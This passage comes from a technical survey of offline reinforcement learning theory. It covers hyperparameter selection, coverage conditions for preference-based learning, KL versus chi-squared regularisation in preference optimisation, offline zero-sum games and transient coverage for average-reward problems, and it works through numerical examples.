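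Choosing the penalty weight by predicted return repeats the optimizer's curse, this time across policies. In the three-arm log, CQL's policies for α = 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005 have estimated returns of 0.622, 0.724 and 0.882. The weakest penalty gives the highest estimate, but its policy has a true return of 0.396. Held-out data may not help, because if each half of the log contains one of arm C's two records, C looks perfect in both. CQL's inequality still holds for the selected policy, but with ζ = 2.04 it allows a loss of any size. The problem is worse for MOPO and MOReL, because their lower bounds are valid only if the penalty is large enough, and selection by predicted return favours penalties that are too small.

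Tuning α automatically replaces the choice of α with the choice of a budget, τ. In *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) say that CQL is often too pessimistic, and they penalise the values of unfamiliar states instead of actions. Their algorithm raises α when those values exceed the values of logged states by more than τ, and lowers it otherwise. CQL adjusts its α in a similar way on continuous control tasks.

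Evaluating the candidate policies offline instead has its own difficulties. Importance sampling is reliable only over short horizons. Fitted value methods have settings of their own to choose, and Jiang and Xie point out that the standard ones cannot choose between even two candidate value functions, one of them exactly right, without an extra function class that contains the Bellman updates of both. An algorithm called BVFT avoids this requirement by grouping state-action pairs whose values are nearly equal under each candidate, then testing each candidate on the grouped problem. Its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the logged data must cover every grouped problem, a condition that is hard to interpret or check.

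The alternative is an algorithm that is safe over a wide range of settings, a property Zhu and colleagues call robust policy improvement. Of the eight algorithms with guarantees that they compare, only ATAC and A-Crab have it. ATAC's deep implementation weakens this protection. Jiang and Xie note that its code learns values by the usual step-by-step updates, which largely fix the values of later steps before fitting those of earlier ones. Pessimism about the start of a run then has little influence on the estimates for later steps, and the proof no longer applies.

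## Coverage in preference learning, games and average-reward problems

With pessimism, the log needs to cover only one good policy, but the standard proof assumes that the log records rewards, that no opponent affects the outcome, and that discounting limits how long a mistake can matter. If any of these assumptions fails, covering one good policy may not be enough.

### Comparisons reveal only differences

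People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to score each one. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) study logs of N pairs of runs, each pair labelled with the run judged better. A run with return R₁ is judged better than a run with return R₀ with probability Φ(R₁ − R₀), where Φ is an increasing function. Φ is usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

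Adding the same amount to every return changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the level of the returns. Suppose a log contains unlimited comparisons of option A with option B and none involving C, and the function class contains two reward functions that fit it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 (true) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reward function 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
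| Lowest return | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lowest gain over A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

A learner that maximises the lowest return picks C and loses 0.3 compared with B. Its lower bounds are all valid, but the argument fails at the claim that a well-covered policy's bound is close to its true return. B's true return is 0.6, but its bound stays at 0.1 however many comparisons of A and B the log contains.

Measuring each policy against a reference removes the unknown level of the reward. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case gain over a reference distribution of runs. With A as the reference, FREEHAND picks B.

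The log must therefore cover the comparison policy π′ relative to the reference. For a candidate reward function r and two runs, let e_r be the true difference in return minus the difference that r predicts. The relative coverage coefficient is

C_rel = max over r of (average of e_r between π′ and the reference) / √(average of e_r² over the logged pairs),

or 0 if this is negative. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss against π′ is at most of order

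κ × C_rel × √(log(|G|/δ)/N),

where G is the class of reward functions and κ is one over the smallest slope of Φ. (The theorem also covers infinite classes.) For the logistic function, κ is about 5 when returns lie in [0,1] but about 22,000 when they lie in [0,10]. If one run is far better than the other, almost every judge prefers it, so the comparison gives little information about the size of the difference.

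In the earlier dosing problem, suppose every logged pair compares doses x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. If the reward is linear and the lower dose is the reference, the policy that always gives x = 1 has C_rel = 1.1/0.2 = 5.5. The log does not need to determine the reward's intercept, because the intercept cancels in every difference.

If π′ is the reference itself, C_rel is 0, so with probability at least 1−δ the learned policy is at least as good as the reference for any log size, provided G contains the true reward function. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one of the two logged distributions as the reference. This resembles relative pessimism in ATAC, but there the rewards were known and the subtraction served only to make the policy safe. Estimating the reference's average return from the log adds an error of order 1/√N. The search over policies is computationally hard in general.

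### One label for a whole run

When people compare complete runs, they don't say which decisions made the difference, so the proof step that uses error on the log to bound error under a new policy no longer works. If rewards are recorded at every step, a small average squared error on the log limits the error at each well-covered state-action pair. One judgement per run limits only the sum of the errors along the run, and large errors at different steps can cancel.

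Suppose a run has two steps, both in the same state, with a choice between actions u and v at each. The log contains only runs that take u and then v, or v and then u, in equal numbers. Each action makes up half of the records at each step, so no policy has a per-step coefficient above 2. But if one action is worth 1 and the other 0, every logged run has a return of 1 whichever action is better. The best policy repeats the better action and has a return of 2, but a learner cannot identify it from the returns of the logged runs, however many there are.

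Zhan and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. When the log may come from any distribution over runs, covering state-action pairs is not enough, even if the return is a sum of per-step rewards. Covering whole runs is enough, but the amount of data needed can again grow exponentially with H.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that per-step coverage is enough if the behaviour policy chooses each action from the current state alone. They use an inequality from earlier work. If g(s,a) is the error at a state-action pair and C is the largest per-step ratio for π, then

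(average over π's runs of Σg)² ≤ H × C × average over logged runs of (Σg)².

In the two-step example, a behaviour policy of this kind would also produce runs that repeat an action, and these show which action is better. In the earlier problem with one state and 20 steps, H × C is 40 for the policy that always takes action 1, while the ratio for whole runs is over a million. For comparisons, the same inequality implies that C_rel is at most √(HC) if the first run of each pair comes from such a policy, the second serves as the reference, and returns are sums of per-step rewards.

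Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, fits per-step rewards whose sums match the labels, and uses them to evaluate and improve a policy pessimistically. When each of n runs has one noisy score between 0 and H, OPAC's loss is at most of order H²√(C/n), up to logarithmic factors. This bound assumes that the reward class contains the true rewards and that the value class is Bellman complete for every candidate reward function. A matching lower bound holds even for a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions.

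A rough calculation explains the H². If the score is either 0 or H, its standard deviation can be of order H, so n runs determine the effect of each action only to within about H/√n. Errors of this size at H steps add up to H²/√n. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes H times as many runs as the known lower bound for rewards recorded at every step. The bound for comparisons has the same form as the bound for scores, with extra constants that depend on how informative the comparisons are.

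The result depends on the return being a sum. Suppose instead that a run counts as a success only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need on the order of 2^H runs, even when C is at most 2. With 20 steps and 10,000 runs, their bound gives an average loss of at least 0.245 on some problem of this kind whose best policy always succeeds. Almost every logged run fails, and a failure doesn't show which step caused it.

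### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and a reference model π_ref generates the pairs. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy π from π_ref. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises this objective without fitting a separate reward model, by writing the reward of a response in terms of log(π/π_ref).

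Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated rewards on responses from π_ref. Under a policy π, the average error can be as large as about ε√C₂, where C₂ is the second moment of π/π_ref. The KL penalty grows only logarithmically with this ratio, so it may not offset the error.

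For example, suppose ε = 0.01, β = 0.05 and the policy always gives a response that π_ref gives once in 10,000 times. The estimated reward can be too high by 1, the whole reward range, but the KL penalty is only 0.05 × log(10,000) = 0.46. Replacing the KL divergence with half the χ²-divergence would raise the penalty to about 250. Under KL, the step that controls overestimation fails because the penalised estimate is no longer a reliable lower bound for the learned policy.

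The penalty strength β also limits how far the regularised optimum can depart from π_ref. With rewards in [0,1], the optimum's density ratio to π_ref can be of order e^(1/β) under a KL penalty alone, but is at most of order 1 + 1/β when a χ² penalty is added. At β = 0.05, these expressions are about 485 million and 21.

χPO, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, uses both penalties. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's objective with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and limits extreme values. The proof bounds the overestimation of the learned policy by ε√C₂ − βC₂/2, ignoring constants. This is at most ε²/(2β) whatever C₂ is, so the learned policy's own coverage disappears from the guarantee.

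For rewards in [0,1], a policy class Π that contains the regularised optimum, and bounded implicit rewards, the loss against any policy π′ is at most of order

√(C₂ log(|Π|/δ)/N) + βC₂ + log(|Π|/δ)/(βN),

where C₂ now belongs to π′. With the best β for that policy, the bound becomes

√(C₂ log(|Π|/δ)/N).

Choosing this β requires knowing C₂. If C₂ is unknown, setting β in proportion to √(log(|Π|/δ)/N) gives a bound that holds for all comparison policies at once, but with C₂ in place of √C₂. For rewards in [0,R], the Bradley–Terry model adds factors that grow exponentially with R.

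Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. Here are the numbers for 1,000 comparisons:

| Response | Share under π_ref | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good but rare | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad but rare | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Bad and common | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

With probability about 14 percent, neither rare response appears in the log. A reward function that swaps the two then fits exactly as well as the true one, and the learner may pick it. No method could find the good response from such a log, but a sensible one should still choose the safe response, which has C₂ = 2. The policies that maximise the two penalised objectives under the wrong estimate are:

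| β | KL: chance of rare bad response | KL: density ratio | KL: true reward | χPO: chance of rare bad response | χPO: density ratio | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 257 | 0.433 | 0.3% | 5.8 | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 1,913 | 0.022 | 0.5% | 10.3 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 2,000 | 0.000 | 2.4% | 48.7 | 0.488 |

At β = 0.05, the KL policy earns much less than π_ref, which earns about 0.25. A larger β would protect it, but would cost reward on other problems. With N comparisons, the KL policy gives the rare bad response at least as often as the safe one unless β exceeds 1/(2 log N). At that strength, if two equally common responses differ in reward by about 1.3β, the KL policy loses 0.28β even when the estimates are exact. This loss is 0.020 for N = 1,000 and 0.010 for N = 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much data only halves it. (The fast rates for KL regularisation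 don't conflict with this, because they measure the loss in the regularised objective.)

Huang and colleagues also tested χPO on summarising online posts, with a language model of about one billion parameters. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how often each summary beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
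| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods were about equal. χPO had a large advantage when the penalty was weak or training was long, although χPO also got worse with four passes at β = 0.05. These results fit the theory, but they come from one small model on one task.

### Games need data on deviations

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The obvious extension of single-policy coverage would require the log to cover this pair.

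Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that this is not enough. In the two games below, the row player wants a high payoff and the column player a low one.

| | Game 1: b₁ | Game 1: b₂ | Game 2: b₁ | Game 2: b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The games differ only in the payoff for (a₂, b₁). The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2. If the log omits (a₂, b₁) and contains the other three action pairs equally often, it covers the equilibrium of either game with a coefficient of 3, but a learner can't tell which game generated the log.

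The usual measure of failure is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by each responding optimally to the other's strategy. The gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games, whatever pair of strategies the learner picks. Pessimism does worse, with a gap of 0.5 in both games, because the row player assumes the missing payoff is 0 and plays a₁, while the column player assumes it is 1 and plays b₂.

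To see which step fails, let L be a lower bound on each payoff and b the penalty, and suppose the row player picks the strategy μ̂ with the highest worst-case value of L. If μ* is the equilibrium strategy and V* the value of the game, then

worst-case payoff of μ̂ ≥ min over ν of L(μ̂,ν)

≥ min over ν of L(μ*,ν)

≥ V* − 2b(μ*,ν̂),

where ν̂ is the opposing strategy that minimises L against μ*. In a problem with one decision-maker, the final penalty depends only on the comparison policy, which is fixed before anyone sees the data. Here it also depends on ν̂, which varies with the estimates and may be any opposing strategy. In game 2, ν̂ is b₁, and the log has no data on b₁ against a₂.

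The log must therefore cover μ* paired with every column strategy and ν* paired with every row strategy. Cui and Du call this condition unilateral concentration. Its coefficient is the largest density ratio over all these pairs. They prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general, since the two games above violate unilateral concentration at only one pair of actions.

Unilateral coverage may still require far less than data on every pair of actions. If each player has 100 actions and uses only one at equilibrium, the log must contain 199 of the 10,000 pairs. But in rock-paper-scissors, where both equilibrium strategies use every action, the log must contain all nine pairs.

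When the number of runs n is large enough, an algorithm that keeps a lower estimate for one player and an upper estimate for the other achieves a duality gap of order √(C × S|A||B|H³/n), where C is the unilateral coefficient and |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions available to the two players. The lower bound lacks the factor |A||B|, and Cui and Du leave open whether the upper bound needs it. The factor disappears from the upper bound when the players take turns.

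The same difficulty can arise when preferences are circular, so that people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No reward function can represent such preferences, so the goal becomes finding the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Huang and colleagues give an example with two possible preference models, where the log covers this policy with a coefficient of at most 2. However many comparisons a learner has, its average duality gap is at least 1/8 under one of the two models. The single-policy guarantee for χPO therefore depends on the assumption that preferences come from a reward function.

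### Average reward and the way back

Some systems run indefinitely, and the goal is to maximize the long-run average reward per step. The share of time an optimal policy spends outside certain states then approaches zero. It may pass through these other states, called transient states, only at the start or after an accident.

As γ approaches 1, a policy's occupancy approaches its long-run distribution, so the usual coefficient C* stops requiring data on transient states. In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) show that such data can be essential. Their example has two actions, "stay" and "leave", and two states, with reward 1 in state 1 and reward 0 in state 2. "Leave" succeeds with probability 1/m in state 1 and 1/T in state 2. The optimal policy stays in state 1 and leaves state 2, so its long-run distribution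 is entirely in state 1.

Let m = 10,000 and T = 100, and suppose the log has 10,000 records of each action in state 1 and 100 of each in state 2. The log has about a 13 percent chance of containing no move between the states, in which case the two actions look identical. A learner might then choose "leave" in state 1 and "stay" in state 2. This policy eventually moves to state 2 and remains there, so its long-run average reward is 0 instead of 1.

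Confusing the actions in state 1 does little harm by itself. A policy that always chooses "leave" returns from state 2 after about 100 steps and still earns an average reward of 0.99. Discounting would also make the problem hard to see, because with γ = 0.99 and a start in state 1, even the policy that gets stuck loses only about 1 percent of the optimal return.

The argument fails at the claim that penalties along a well-covered path become small. A penalty depends on the number of records and on how much the values of possible next states differ. With discounting, that difference can't exceed 1/(1−γ), but this limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Suppose the log has 10,000 records of "stay" in state 1, with no move to state 2, and no records from state 2. A cautious learner might still allow a 0.1 percent chance per step of moving to state 2, and must assume that it could never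 return. Its lower bound on the average reward from state 1 falls from 0.91 at γ = 0.99 to 0.50 at γ = 0.999 and 0.09 at γ = 0.9999.

If the learner knew how to return within 100 steps on average, the lower bound on the long-run average would be about 0.91 without discounting. More records of state 1 would bring the bound closer to 1, even with no more data on state 2.

The condition of Zurek and colleagues formalises this. For a policy π, the policy hitting radius is

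T_hit = min over s* of max over s₀ of (expected time for π to reach s* from s₀).

In the example, T_hit is 100 for the optimal policy, with s* as state 1. Let d(s) be the long-run share of time that the optimal policy spends in state s, and n(s) the number of records of its action there. Transient coverage requires, up to constants and logarithms,

n(s) ≥ m × d(s) + T_hit² for every state s,

where m now stands for the effective size of the log. The loss in average reward is then at most of order √(S(h+1)/m), where h is the largest difference between states in the total reward that the optimal policy expects relative to its long-run average. In the example, h is also 100, because starting in state 2 costs about 100 steps of reward. Apart from logarithms, the T_hit² term does not grow with m, so a fixed amount of data on transient states is enough for the loss to approach zero.

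Zurek and colleagues also prove that, in general, it is not enough for the number of transient records to be proportional to T_hit, even with unlimited data from the long-run distribution. In their hard cases, state 2 has many copies of the "stay" action, so an action chosen at random rarely leads back. The number of transient records their theorem requires is therefore within a factor of about T_hit of the minimum.

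The algorithm is a form of pessimistic value iteration with 1/(1−γ) set to the total number of records. Its penalty depends on differences between state values rather than the full range 1/(1−γ). Such a penalty could lower an estimate when the value of a good next state rises, so the algorithm cuts off the highest next-state values that have too little support in the log. It does not need T_hit, h or m as inputs.

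Earlier guarantees for average reward required only coverage of the long-run distribution, but they also depended on how long the worst policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. In these hard cases that time grows with m, so the earlier bounds hold but are uninformative. The guarantee under transient coverage does not depend on other policies, but it requires data on the target policy's action in every state. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be limiting in practice. For instance, a log from a skilled operator may contain few or no records of how to recover from a state that the operator almost never enters.
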